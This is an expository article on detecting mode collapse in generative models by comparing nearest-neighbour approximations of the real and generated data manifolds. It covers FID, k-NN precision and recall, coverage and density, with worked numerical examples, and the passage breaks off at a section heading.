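# Detecting mode collapse by approximating the manifolds of real and generated data

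## What is mode collapse, and why compare the regions that two sets of samples occupy?

Mode collapse is a failure of generative models, the machine-learning systems that produce images, text or sound resembling their training examples, in which the output varies less than those examples do. A "mode" is a cluster or region where the data distribution has much of its probability, such as one digit class in a collection of handwritten digits. If the collection contains all ten digits in equal number, a model with mode collapse might draw only ones, fours and sevens. Each drawing may look genuine, so inspecting them one at a time would not reveal that seven tenths of the data have no counterpart in the output.

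Many generative models provide no way to look up the probability of an eight, which would reveal the fault immediately. These models turn random numbers into samples, and Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, describe their distributions as "only specified implicitly". Anyone can draw samples, but nobody can efficiently compute the probability of a given image. Even if we could, a model can assign high probability to real images and still produce bad samples. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, considered a mixture that draws from a good model one time in a hundred and from white noise otherwise. Its output is almost all noise, yet its log-likelihood on any image is at most log 100 (about 4.61) below the good model's, while differences between models of 32-by-32-pixel images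 can run into the thousands. We therefore compare the samples themselves, using a finite set of real ones and a finite set of generated ones.

Researchers first noted mode collapse in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, a neural network that makes samples from random inputs, and a discriminator, a second network that learns to separate those samples from real data. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, warns of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator sends too many inputs to the same output. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common, for instance many pictures with one colour theme or many views of the same dog. The tutorial gives a possible cause. Training should find the generator that does best against the best discriminator, but the usual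 simultaneous updates can behave as if the discriminator were fixed first. The generator then does best by sending every input to the single point the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator learns to reject that point, and the generator moves to another. On toy data made of several clusters, the output cycled from cluster to cluster and never covered them all.

The problem persists now that GANs are no longer dominant. Diffusion and flow-matching models, which turn noise into an image gradually and need no discriminator, also lose variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that in text-to-image models of both types, samples for a prompt often converge on a stereotyped picture even when the random seed changes. In an example from *SubFlow* (2026), flow matching with 100 steps covers all the modes, while MeanFlow, a one-step method, concentrates on the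 dominant subclusters. Fine-tuning can also reduce variety, and *DiverseGRPO* (2025) attempts to prevent this when developers tune image generators with reinforcement learning.

### Three ways to lose variety

A model trained on handwritten digits may never draw an eight, or may draw one only once in a thousand samples when eights make up a tenth of the data. Both failures are called mode dropping. A model may also draw all ten digits in the right proportions, but each in a single handwriting. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) call this intra-mode collapse in *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, and they point out that a classifier that only counts digit labels cannot detect it. They found it still widespread in the leading GANs of that time, which generated some facial identities too often.

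*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) draws a slightly different distinction. In this paper's terms, mode dropping concerns whether the output reaches every region of the data, and intra-mode collapse concerns how probability is spread within the regions it reaches. The scarce eights do not fit neatly into either category. The generator does produce some, so a map of the regions its samples occupy has no gap, and only counting the samples in each region would reveal the shortage.

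Mode collapse is different from model collapse, which is the decline of successive models when each one trains on the output of the last. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) studies both. In the first generation, a diffusion model trained on real digits lost variance within its modes, which is mode collapse. Training further generations on the synthetic digits reduced the variance further. So mode collapse can contribute to model collapse, but it can occur without synthetic training data.

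### Regions, supports and distances

To speak of the region that a set of samples occupies, we treat each sample as a point in space. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Real photographs fill hardly any of this space. As *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) notes, pixels picked uniformly at random almost never form a meaningful picture. The manifold hypothesis, as stated in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), is the stronger claim that data in a space of $D$ dimensions often lie on an unknown manifold, roughly a smooth curved surface, of lower dimension $d^*$. We can think of $d^*$ as the number of factors of variation needed to specify a point on the surface. For a face, these might include pose, lighting and age.

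The 2021 paper calls the hypothesis controversial for natural images, though it cites considerable evidence that it holds at least approximately. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) tested a looser version on common image datasets and found that the data lie on several disconnected pieces of different dimensions. This picture fits mode collapse more naturally because a generator can miss an entire piece.

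The support of a distribution is the set of points where it can produce samples. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, the support is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. For continuous data, every single point has probability zero, so mathematicians define the support as the smallest closed set that contains all the probability. Nobody knows the support of "photographs of dogs", so a tester has to build an approximate manifold from a finite set of samples, most often by drawing a ball around each sample that reaches one of its near neighbours.

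Any such construction depends on a measure of distance, and the obvious one, the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values, works badly. Theis and colleagues showed this with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They cropped a 28-by-28-pixel window from the corner of each image, then moved the window diagonally one pixel at a time and looked for each shifted crop's nearest neighbour among the original crops. The shifted crops looked practically the same as the originals, but in their examples a shift of two pixels was enough to make a different photograph the nearest neighbour. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) reports a related failure. In pixel space, two distance-based measures did not rise when generated images were mixed into a set of real ones, although they should have.

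The usual remedy is to pass every image through a neural network already trained to classify photographs and record the activations of one of its late layers. These activations form the image's feature vector, and the space of such vectors is the feature space. As Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) describe in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, most image metrics embed both sets in feature space, build some representation of each distribution there, and measure the discrepancy. The reasoning is that distances between feature vectors track human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do, although the choice of network also affects the results.

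### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The best-known measure built this way does not estimate regions at all. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They passed the real images through Inception-v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, took the feature vectors from its last pooling layer, and computed their mean $m_w$ and covariance matrix $C_w$. They did the same for 50,000 generated images, which gives $m$ and $C$. Treating each set as a multidimensional normal distribution, they defined the distance by

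$$d^2 = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term measures how far apart the centres of the two clouds are, and the second compares their spread and orientation. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(m - m_w)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma_w)^2$, where the sigmas are standard deviations. Lower is better, and the score is zero only when the two clouds have the same mean and covariance.

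FID responds to missing modes, but the score alone does not identify them as the cause. Suppose the data are half cats and half dogs, and the model generates only cats. Now swap the two sets, so that the data are all cats and the model generates half cats and half dogs. FID is symmetric in the two sets, so both models receive the same score, although the first misses half the variety of its data and the second generates unwanted images half the time.

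Real models show the same ambiguity. Sajjadi and colleagues compared two GANs trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with FIDs of 32 and 29. The model with an FID of 32 drew realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other drew poor digits that appeared to cover all ten. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found two configurations of the face generator StyleGAN with almost equal FIDs. One produced high-quality faces with limited variety, and the other produced varied faces that were nearly all broken. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) gives a hypothetical example in which sharp pictures of only men might score the same as blurry pictures of both sexes.

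*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that FID was still the most widely used score as of November 2026, but that it has become saturated. StyleGAN-XL, a later GAN, and DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, have similar FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92. In the feature space of a newer network, however, the average distance from a real image to its nearest generated image is clearly larger for StyleGAN-XL (62.56 against 53.91 on the paper's scale), which suggests that it covers the real data less well.

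Vashist and colleagues also scored random subsets of real ImageNet photographs against the full training set of 1.2 million. Ten thousand photographs, less than 1% of the set, obtained an FID of 4.13, and fifty thousand obtained 0.85. A program that only replayed those ten thousand photographs would therefore look like a respectable generator. The experiment shows that a small fraction of the data is enough to match its mean and covariance, but it is weaker evidence about dropped modes, because a random subset of ten thousand still contains all the common kinds of picture.

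### Ideal precision and recall

Two numbers can separate what FID merges. Researchers usually call the two qualities fidelity, meaning how realistic the individual samples are, and diversity, meaning how much of the variety in the real data they reproduce. Write $P$ for the distribution of real data and $Q$ for that of the model. In the definition that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues adopt,

$$\text{precision} = Q(\mathrm{supp}\,P), \qquad \text{recall} = P(\mathrm{supp}\,Q).$$

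Precision is the probability that a random generated sample falls within the support of the real data, and recall is the probability that a random real sample falls within the support of the model. The model that drew only cats has precision 1 and recall 0.5. Swapping the real and generated sets gives precision 0.5 and recall 1. The generator of ones, fours and sevens has precision 1 and recall 0.3 if it produces those digits in every style found in the data. If it produces only one style of each digit, its support shrinks to three small regions and recall falls towards zero.

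The scarce eights do not lower recall, because a support includes everywhere samples can fall, regardless of how often they fall there. Sajjadi and colleagues wanted to account for frequencies, so they defined a curve of precision and recall values. The two probabilities above are the maximum precision and the maximum recall on this curve. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replied that these two values are enough to distinguish sample quality from coverage.

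Under the ideal definition, a model that adds even a trace of normally distributed noise to its output has a recall of exactly 1, however badly it has collapsed, because the support of a normal distribution is the whole space. The ideal quantities are therefore informative only if the supports are confined to limited regions. In practice, the results depend heavily on how the manifold is approximated and whether the approximation stays close to the samples.

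### Truncation as a controlled collapse

To check a measure of diversity, an experimenter needs models whose loss of variety is known beforehand. Truncation provides them without retraining. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) applied it to BigGAN, their generator for ImageNet pictures, in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. A GAN starts each image from a vector of random numbers, which in this case came from a normal distribution. Brock and colleagues redrew every number whose magnitude exceeded a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, the individual images improved but the set became more uniform. FID improved at first because of the gain in quality, then got much worse as the variety disappeared.

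StyleGAN has a smoother version. Its generator first converts the random input into an intermediate vector $w$, and *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives the rule

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}),$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of all such vectors. At $\psi = 1$ nothing changes. Smaller values pull every vector towards the centre, and at $\psi = 0$ they all coincide there, at what amounts to an average face.

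Truncation is useful for testing because the correct result is known at one extreme, and so is the direction of change on the way there. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues expected precision to approach 1 and recall to approach 0 as $\psi$ went to 0, and they judged their own estimates and those of Sajjadi and colleagues against that expectation. But truncation squeezes the whole output towards the middle, which is more like producing every digit in a single handwriting than like leaving out the eights. A measure that tracks truncation accurately could therefore still miss the loss of one class. Truncation also doesn't work on every network. Some of the larger BigGAN models produced saturated, damaged images when truncated, and only 16% of the models could be truncated successfully without a special regularisation term in training, compared with 60% with it.

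## How do nearest-neighbour balls turn samples into a coverage test?

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2019) made ideal precision and recall measurable by replacing each unknown support with a region built from samples, and each probability with a count. Their method is still commonly used to report precision and recall for images. Vashist and Li (2026) applied it in *ROMS-IMLE* with the settings they call the most common in the field. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) uses the same two metrics to evaluate 50,000 generated images.

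### Building the two regions

The tester starts with equal numbers of real and generated images, usually 50,000 of each, and passes them through a classifier network to obtain feature vectors. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used VGG-16 and took the activations after its second fully connected layer. Images with nearby feature vectors tend to show the same kind of thing. They also tried a perceptual distance built from the network's convolutional layers, but it worked considerably worse. They presumed that it puts too much weight on exact positions within the image, and two images in a sparse sample rarely match that closely.

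Write $\Phi_r$ for the set of real feature vectors and $\Phi_g$ for the set of generated ones. Around each vector $\phi'$ in a set $\Phi$ we draw a ball that just reaches $\mathrm{NN}_k(\phi', \Phi)$, the $k$th nearest other vector in the same set. The approximate manifold is the union of these balls, which Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Rarity Score*, write out as

$$\mathrm{manifold}_k(\Phi) = \bigcup_{\phi' \in \Phi} B_k(\phi', \Phi), \qquad B_k(\phi', \Phi) = \{\phi : \|\phi - \phi'\| \le \|\phi' - \mathrm{NN}_k(\phi', \Phi)\|\}.$$

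We build the balls separately for the real and generated sets, so the size of each ball depends only on samples from its own set.

Statisticians have estimated supports with unions of balls since at least 1980, when the Devroye–Wise estimator was published. *Estimation of surface area* (2020) describes this estimator, which gives every sample a ball of the same radius and shrinks that radius towards zero as the number of samples grows. A single radius suits data that are about equally dense everywhere. A nearest-neighbour radius varies with density, so the balls are larger where samples are sparser.

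To test whether a point $\phi$ lies in the region, we look for one ball that contains it:

$$f(\phi, \Phi) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|\phi - \phi'\| \le \|\phi' - \mathrm{NN}_k(\phi', \Phi)\| \text{ for at least one } \phi' \in \Phi, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The radius on the right belongs to the centre of the ball, $\phi'$. The distance from $\phi$ to its own neighbours plays no part. Precision and recall are then two averages of this function:

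$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|\Phi_g|} \sum_{\phi_g \in \Phi_g} f(\phi_g, \Phi_r), \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{|\Phi_r|} \sum_{\phi_r \in \Phi_r} f(\phi_r, \Phi_g).$$

To measure precision, we check whether each generated image lies inside the ball around at least one real image. To measure recall, we check whether each real image lies inside the ball around at least one generated image, meaning the generator could plausibly have made it. If the generator has dropped a mode, the real images in that mode lie outside every generated ball, and recall goes down.

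### An example with twelve numbers

Suppose each sample has a single feature, so a ball is an interval. The real samples are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, which form two modes. The generated samples are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.8. Take $k = 1$.

Each of the six real samples is at distance 1 from its nearest real neighbour, so each real ball has radius 1. Together, the balls cover the intervals from −1 to 3 and from 9 to 13. All six generated samples lie in the first interval, so precision is 6/6 = 1.

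The generated samples sit closer together, so their balls are smaller:

| Generated sample | Nearest other generated sample | Radius | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 to 2.1 |

The balls around the generated samples together cover the interval from −0.1 to 2.1. This interval contains the real samples 0, 1 and 2 but not 10, 11 and 12, so recall is 3/6 = 0.5. The generator has missed the right-hand mode, which lowers recall from 1 by exactly that mode's share of the real data. The one-feature version of FID is about 45 here and stays the same if we swap the real and generated sets, whereas the swap changes (precision, recall) from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1).

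The example also shows why the radius should adapt. If every ball had a radius of 0.3, the generated samples 0.5 and 1.5 would fall into gaps between the real balls, and precision would drop to 4/6 even though nothing is wrong with those samples.

### The cost in pairwise distances

Finding the radii requires the distance between every pair of real samples and every pair of generated samples. Testing membership requires the distance from every real sample to every generated one. With 50,000 samples in each set, that makes 1.25 billion distances within each set and 2.5 billion between them, about five billion in all. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues needed about eight minutes for this on one GPU. FID took about four minutes on the same data, and generating the 50,000 images took about fourteen.

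Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Precision and Recall Metrics for Assessing Generative Models using Hubness-aware Sampling* that computing the test on $n$ samples takes time of order $n^2 \log n$, where the logarithm comes from sorting the distances, and memory of order $n^2$. In their measurements, 70,000 images took 144 seconds and 19.9 GB of memory, and 120,000 images took 238 seconds and 37 GB. They proposed using only the balls around hubs, which are samples that often appear among the nearest neighbours of other samples. This works because a point counts as inside the region if any one ball contains it, and the balls around hubs contain nearly all the points that any ball contains. Using only hubs reduced the 70,000-image case to 75 seconds and 14.2 GB, and changed the scores by between 0.4% and 2.3% across the models and datasets they tried.

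### Clusters with a known answer

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested the method on points in a plane, drawn from ten normal distributions that each served as a mode. The real data covered modes 1 to 5. An imaginary generator covered only mode 1 at first, then modes 1 and 2, and so on up to all ten. Each measurement used 20,000 real and 20,000 generated points, with $k = 3$.

A generator that divides its samples equally among $m$ modes should have precision 1 and recall $m/5$ when $m$ is at most 5. For larger $m$, recall should stay at 1 and precision should fall to $5/m$. For example, the correct recall is 0.6 with three modes, and the correct precision is 0.625 with eight. The method returned the correct values at all ten steps.

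In theory, these values should all be 1, because normal distributions have unlimited support. The balls stop close to the samples, so the generator with a single mode gets a recall of one fifth, which is what a tester wants. The setting was easy, though, because each mode held at least 2,000 points in only two dimensions, so neighbouring points lay much closer together than neighbouring modes. The experiment shows that the method counts missing modes correctly when the modes are distinct and well sampled, but image features may satisfy neither condition.

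### Four versions of a face generator

For real image models, there is no exact answer to check the numbers against, so the evidence is whether they match what people see in the pictures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose four StyleGAN set-ups, trained on the FFHQ collection of face photographs, that differed in truncation and training time.

| Set-up | What the images look like | FID | Precision | Recall |
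|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good faces, very similar in pose, colour and background | 91.7 | High | Low |
| B | Good faces with more variety | 16.9 | Somewhat lower than A | Higher than A |
| C | More colour schemes, hats and sunglasses; some distorted faces | 4.5 | Lower than B | Higher than B |
| D | Varied, but nearly all broken | 16.7 | Much lower than C | About the same as C |

FID ranks the set-ups C, D, B, A, from best to worst. It places D marginally ahead of B, although it is hard to think of a use for which anyone would prefer D. The two differ clearly in precision. FID also places A far behind the other three. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues take this as evidence that FID gives much more weight to variety than to quality. The earlier method of Sajjadi and colleagues rated B, C and D as almost perfect and gave the lowest precision to A, the set-up with the best pictures.

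For a finer test, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues took one StyleGAN generator and varied the truncation parameter $\psi$ from 0 (only the average face) to 1 (no truncation). At $\psi = 0$, precision was high and recall was zero. As $\psi$ rose, precision fell and recall increased, as they had expected. Recall was zero at $\psi = 0$ because when the generated vectors nearly coincide, even the third nearest neighbour is very close, so the balls shrink until they contain no real images. At $\psi = 1$, recall was still well below 1. Snapshots from one ordinary training run had recalls of very roughly 0.3 to 0.45, so by this measure the generator missed more than half of the real faces.

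Mode collapse usually arises during training, whereas truncation is applied afterwards, so experiments that change the training are closer to the real problem. StyleGAN normally includes a layer that computes how much the images in a batch differ, which its developers added to encourage variety. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained a version without it. They had found that FID can change by up to 14% between consecutive snapshots of the same run, so for each version they compared only the snapshots that no other beat on both precision and recall. Removing the layer shifted the balance considerably from recall towards precision and raised the best FID from 4.43 to 8.58. Also weakening one of the training penalties by a factor of 100 shifted the balance further and raised FID to 10.34.

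FID would also have revealed the problem in these cases. However, randomly shifting the discriminator's input images by up to 16 pixels increased precision and reduced recall, while the best FID improved slightly, from 4.43 to 4.27. Someone who tracked only FID would have adopted this change without noticing the loss of variety.

Liang and colleagues computed the original measure for several generators of FFHQ faces. StyleGAN2 and VQ-VAE-2, a model that builds images from a learned set of discrete codes, both had a precision of 0.716, but recall was 0.493 for StyleGAN2 and 0.162 for VQ-VAE-2.

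Researchers still use precision and recall to tell whether an improvement in FID comes from better quality, better coverage, or both. Vashist and Li trained a one-step generator to produce some output close to every real image, and measured the effect of each change to their method on a small set of flower photographs. Supervising the network at several resolutions reduced FID from 62.61 to 31.24, while precision rose from 0.45 to 0.79 and recall from 0.46 to 0.72. A loss function less sensitive to bad matches then reduced FID to 13.90, while precision rose to 0.93 and recall only to 0.73. By these measures, the first change improved both quality and coverage, while the second improved quality but barely changed coverage.

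### Classes that FID flatters

BigGAN generates images for each of ImageNet's thousand classes, and its developers had listed some classes as easy for it and others as difficult. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues examined four easy classes and four difficult ones. For each class, they used all the training images, about 1,300, and an equal number of generated images. They repeated the measurement at truncation settings from 0.3 to 1.

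| Class | Listed as | FID without truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Great Pyrenees | Easy | 30.0 |
| Egyptian cat | Easy | 39.2 |
| Broccoli | Easy | 40.2 |
| Lemon | Easy | 46.4 |
| Baseball player | Difficult | 49.2 |
| Bubble | Difficult | 63.5 |
| Park bench | Difficult | 80.3 |
| Trumpet | Difficult | 100.4 |

Precision was high at every setting for the classes the developers listed as easy, and clearly lower for those they listed as difficult. Recall, however, was very low for "Lemon" and "Broccoli" despite their good FIDs, which implies that the generator missed much of the variety in those photographs. The four difficult classes had clearly higher recall, and the dog and cat classes had similar recall to them.

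Kynkäänniemi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the low variety within the easy classes. Lemons differ little from one another, so a generator can miss most of their differences and still match the mean and covariance fairly well. If all the feature vectors of a class, real and generated, moved halfway towards a common point, FID would fall to a quarter of its value, because both of its terms scale with the square of distance. Precision and recall would stay the same, because the radii of the balls and the distances between samples would all halve. A low FID for a uniform class may therefore only reflect how similar its pictures are, whereas recall measures coverage relative to the distances between lemons.

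This makes recall better suited to comparing classes, but the experiment does not establish that the low values are accurate. Nobody had counted the kinds of lemon photograph that BigGAN failed to produce. For the difficult classes, the researchers relied on their own inspection of the images to claim that the generator had captured much of the variety. Each class also had about 1,300 samples instead of the usual 50,000, so the balls had to span wider gaps between neighbours.

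### Scoring a single image

The membership function gives each image only a 0 or a 1, so it cannot rank images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues turned it into a continuous realism score by comparing the radius of each real ball with the distance from its centre to the generated image:

$$R(\phi_g, \Phi_r) = \max_{\phi_r \in \Phi_r} \frac{\|\phi_r - \mathrm{NN}_k(\phi_r, \Phi_r)\|}{\|\phi_g - \phi_r\|}.$$

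A score of at least 1 means that the image lies inside the ball around at least one real sample, which is also the condition for $f(\phi_g, \Phi_r) = 1$. In the example with twelve numbers, the generated sample 0.2 is 0.2 away from the real sample 0, whose ball has radius 1, so it scores $1/0.2 = 5$. A generated sample at 5 would be 3 away from the nearest real sample and score 0.33.

A large ball can give an unrealistic sample a high score. If the real data also includes a stray sample at 40, its nearest neighbour is at 12, so its ball has radius 28 and stretches from 12 to 68. A generated sample at 25, which resembles nothing in the data, now scores 28/15, or about 1.9. Without the stray sample it would have scored less than 0.1. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore discard the half of the real balls with the largest radii before taking the maximum. They acknowledge that the remaining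 balls give too strict an estimate of the real region, but they found the scores more consistent.

They kept all the balls for precision and recall. They argue that few generated images land in the sparse outer regions, so an occasional mistake hardly affects an average over thousands of images, though it can ruin a single image's score. *Evaluating Post-Training Compression in GANs using Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (2021) calls the pruning a step in the right direction but notes that precision and recall were not protected in the same way. The argument for keeping all the balls assumes that generated images seldom fall into oversized ones, which may not hold for a generator that makes many odd images.

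The score picks out bad images more reliably than good ones. Among 1,000 BigGAN images per class, those with high scores generally showed a clear object and those with low scores often showed an unrecognisable one. *Delaunay Component Analysis for Evaluation of Data Representations* (2022) ranked 1,000 StyleGAN faces by this score and by another single-image measure, based on the length of the links between a generated image and its neighbours in the training data. The two lists of the 100 worst faces shared 83% of their images, and the two lists of the 100 best shared 51%. Unrelated rankings would share about 10%.

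Large balls surround unusual real images, so discarding them lowers the scores of generated images that resemble the rarer part of the data. Han and colleagues sorted the real images in several collections by the distance to their neighbours and found typical pictures at the small end and distinctive ones at the large end. In StyleGAN's output, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues noticed that the faces with the highest scores had less varied backgrounds and accessories, while the low-scoring ones often had hats, microphones or objects in front of the face. They suggested that the generator could not draw such features realistically. That may well be true, but the pruning would lower the scores of these images even if the generator could draw them. Either way, a developer who keeps only the images with high realism is likely to reduce the variety of the set.

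Han and colleagues used the large balls to identify rare images. Their rarity score for a generated image is the radius of the smallest real ball that contains it, and an image outside all the balls gets no score. Typical faces scored lowest, and faces with colourful make-up or elaborate hats scored highest. When they truncated StyleGAN2 more strongly, the scores clustered around a few values, because many images fell into the same real balls.

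### What recall leaves out

A reviewer of the paper by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues objected that ideal precision and recall are both 1 whenever two distributions share a support, however much their densities differ. An experiment in the published paper's appendix supports the objection. It compared seven ways of truncating StyleGAN, and two of the best looked about equally good when plotted by precision and recall. One was the usual rule, which pulls every intermediate vector towards the average. The other, clamping, moves only the unusual vectors, and only as far as the edge of a denser region. Clamping was clearly better when the researchers plotted FID in place of recall, and their inspection of the images supported that ranking. The usual rule had crowded the output towards the centre with little effect on recall, which, they write, "only measures the extent" of a distribution.

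Random replacement showed the same limit in a more extreme form. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced a random subset of the intermediate vectors with the average vector, so a share of the output became the same face. Recall rose slightly even though variety fell. They attribute the increase to the balls, which grow because the remaining vectors have fewer neighbours nearby.

The six generated numbers from the earlier example behave in the same way. If we replace 0.5 and 1.5 with the average of the six, which is 1, the samples become 0.2, 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 and 1.8. The two outermost samples lose their nearest neighbours, so their radii grow from 0.3 to 0.7. The union of the balls, which ran from −0.1 to 2.1, now runs from −0.5 to 2.5. A real sample at 2.3 would now count as covered, although the generator has only replaced two different numbers with two copies of 1.

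## Should the balls surround the real samples or the generated ones?

Recall uses balls drawn around generated samples, so a generator's bad samples can raise its score. In the example with twelve numbers, the real samples are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the generator misses the right-hand mode, which gives a recall of 0.50. If the generator now produces 6 instead of 1.5, the new sample is far from every real sample. Its nearest generated neighbour is 1.8, so its ball has radius 4.2 and runs from 1.8 to 10.2. The ball contains the real sample 10, which raises recall to 4/6, or 0.67. If the generator produced 7 instead of 6, the ball would have radius 5.2 and reach 12.2. All six real samples would then lie inside the generated region and recall would be 1, although the generator would still have produced nothing between 9 and 13.

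### Coverage and density

Naeem and colleagues proposed keeping the balls around the real samples and checking which of them contain a generated sample. They called the result coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\Phi_r|} \sum_{\phi_r \in \Phi_r} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one } \phi_g \in \Phi_g \text{ lies in } B_k(\phi_r, \Phi_r)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Recall and coverage both compare the distance between a real and a generated sample with a radius. For recall, the radius belongs to the generated sample, and for coverage it belongs to the real one. A real sample therefore counts as covered when its nearest generated sample is no farther away than its $k$th nearest real neighbour.

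In the example, every real ball has radius 1. The balls around 0, 1 and 2 contain generated samples but those around 10, 11 and 12 do not, so coverage is 0.50. It stays at 0.50 when the generator produces 6 or 7 instead of 1.5, because neither number falls in a real ball.

Naeem and colleagues centred the balls on the real samples because they expected fewer outliers there than among the generated ones. Generators tend to produce many samples that are both unrealistic and unlike one another, whereas people have usually selected and cleaned the real data. This choice also saves computation, because a tester can compute the real balls once and reuse them for every model, while recall needs new balls for each model and each training snapshot. With 50,000 samples in each set, recall requires computing 3.75 billion distances per snapshot. Coverage requires 2.5 billion per snapshot, plus 1.25 billion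 once for the real set.

The same paper replaces precision with density. If $b(\phi_g)$ is the number of real balls that contain the generated sample $\phi_g$, density is the average of $b(\phi_g)/k$ over the generated set:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{|\Phi_g|} \sum_{\phi_g \in \Phi_g} \frac{b(\phi_g)}{k}.$$

Precision counts a generated sample as fully realistic even if it lies only in one oversized ball around a real outlier, whereas density adds just $1/k$ for that ball. Samples in crowded parts of the real data lie in many balls, so they score higher. Density averages 1 when the two distributions are identical, but it can exceed 1. In the example, each of the original six generated numbers lies in two balls around real numbers, so with $k = 1$ density is 2.

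### What one outlier does

Naeem and colleagues tested all four measures on normal distributions in 64 dimensions. They drew the real samples from a standard normal distribution and the generated samples from the same distribution shifted by $\mu$ in every coordinate, with $\mu$ between −1 and 1. Every measure should fall as $\mu$ moves away from 0, and without outliers they all did. When the generated set included one outlier at +3, recall began to rise again once $\mu$ dropped below −0.4. The real samples then lay between the outlier and the other generated samples, so the outlier's ball extended across them to reach its neighbours. With an outlier in the real set instead, precision likewise rose again when $\mu$ exceeded 0.5. Coverage and density hardly changed in either case.

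They repeated the test with images from StyleGAN, trained on CelebA faces and on LSUN photographs of bedrooms. They ranked the generated images by the distance to their $k$th nearest generated neighbour and split them 10 to 1 into inliers and outliers. The outliers had more distortions and odd content. As the researchers added them to the inliers, recall increased by more than 11% for the faces and 15% for the bedrooms, while coverage increased by less than 2%. The higher recall is unlikely to come from the generated set growing by about a tenth, because extra ordinary samples would bring neighbours closer together and shrink the balls.

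Later work supports the result for recall and coverage. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) ran the shifting test with 25,000 samples in 32 dimensions, a real outlier at 3 and a bad generated sample at −3. Recall was lopsided because the bad sample's ball grew to cover the real set as the other generated samples moved away, but coverage didn't have this problem. In *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, Park and Kim (2023) replaced ordinary images from ADM, a diffusion model, with outliers from the same model. Recall was again vulnerable, while coverage stayed stable.

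Density is less robust than the first tests suggested. Salvy and colleagues found it lopsided too, because of the real outlier. They also measured a density of 2.47 for CIFAR-10 images from ResFlow, an older generator, which would normally indicate excellent fidelity. Of the 50,000 real balls, 48,373 contained no generated image, while four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four balls were centred on unusual images, including a camouflaged cat and a horse that seemed to have only two legs. When the researchers capped every radius at the median, density fell to 0.00. Park and Kim explain that density can be inflated because the balls around several real outliers can overlap. A generated sample inside $s$ of them gains $s/k$, which soon exceeds 1.

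Coverage uses the same oversized balls, and *CADMA* (2026) warns that they can make the estimated region too large around outliers and in sparse areas. But each ball can add only one real sample's share to coverage, or 1/50,000 for ResFlow. Based on the counts above, ResFlow's coverage is about 3%, which is suitably low. Recall has no such limit, because the ball around one stray generated sample adds the share of every real sample it contains.

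### What a perfect generator scores

At $\mu = 0$ in the 64-dimensional test, the generated samples come from the same distribution as the real ones, so the generator is perfect. Precision was still only 0.68 and recall 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97. The recall score means that a third of the real samples fell outside every generated ball. In a similar comparison with 10,000 samples per set in 32 dimensions, Salvy and colleagues obtained 0.78 for recall and 0.96 for coverage.

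The highest recall a tester can expect therefore depends on the data. For the StyleGAN snapshots with recalls of roughly 0.3 to 0.45, we can't subtract the recall from 1 to find the share of real faces that StyleGAN missed, because even a perfect generator might score well below 1 in that feature space. Coverage is easier to interpret because its expected value under identical distributions depends only on $k$ and the two sample counts, and Naeem and colleagues derived a formula for it.

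### Modes that disappear one by one or fade together

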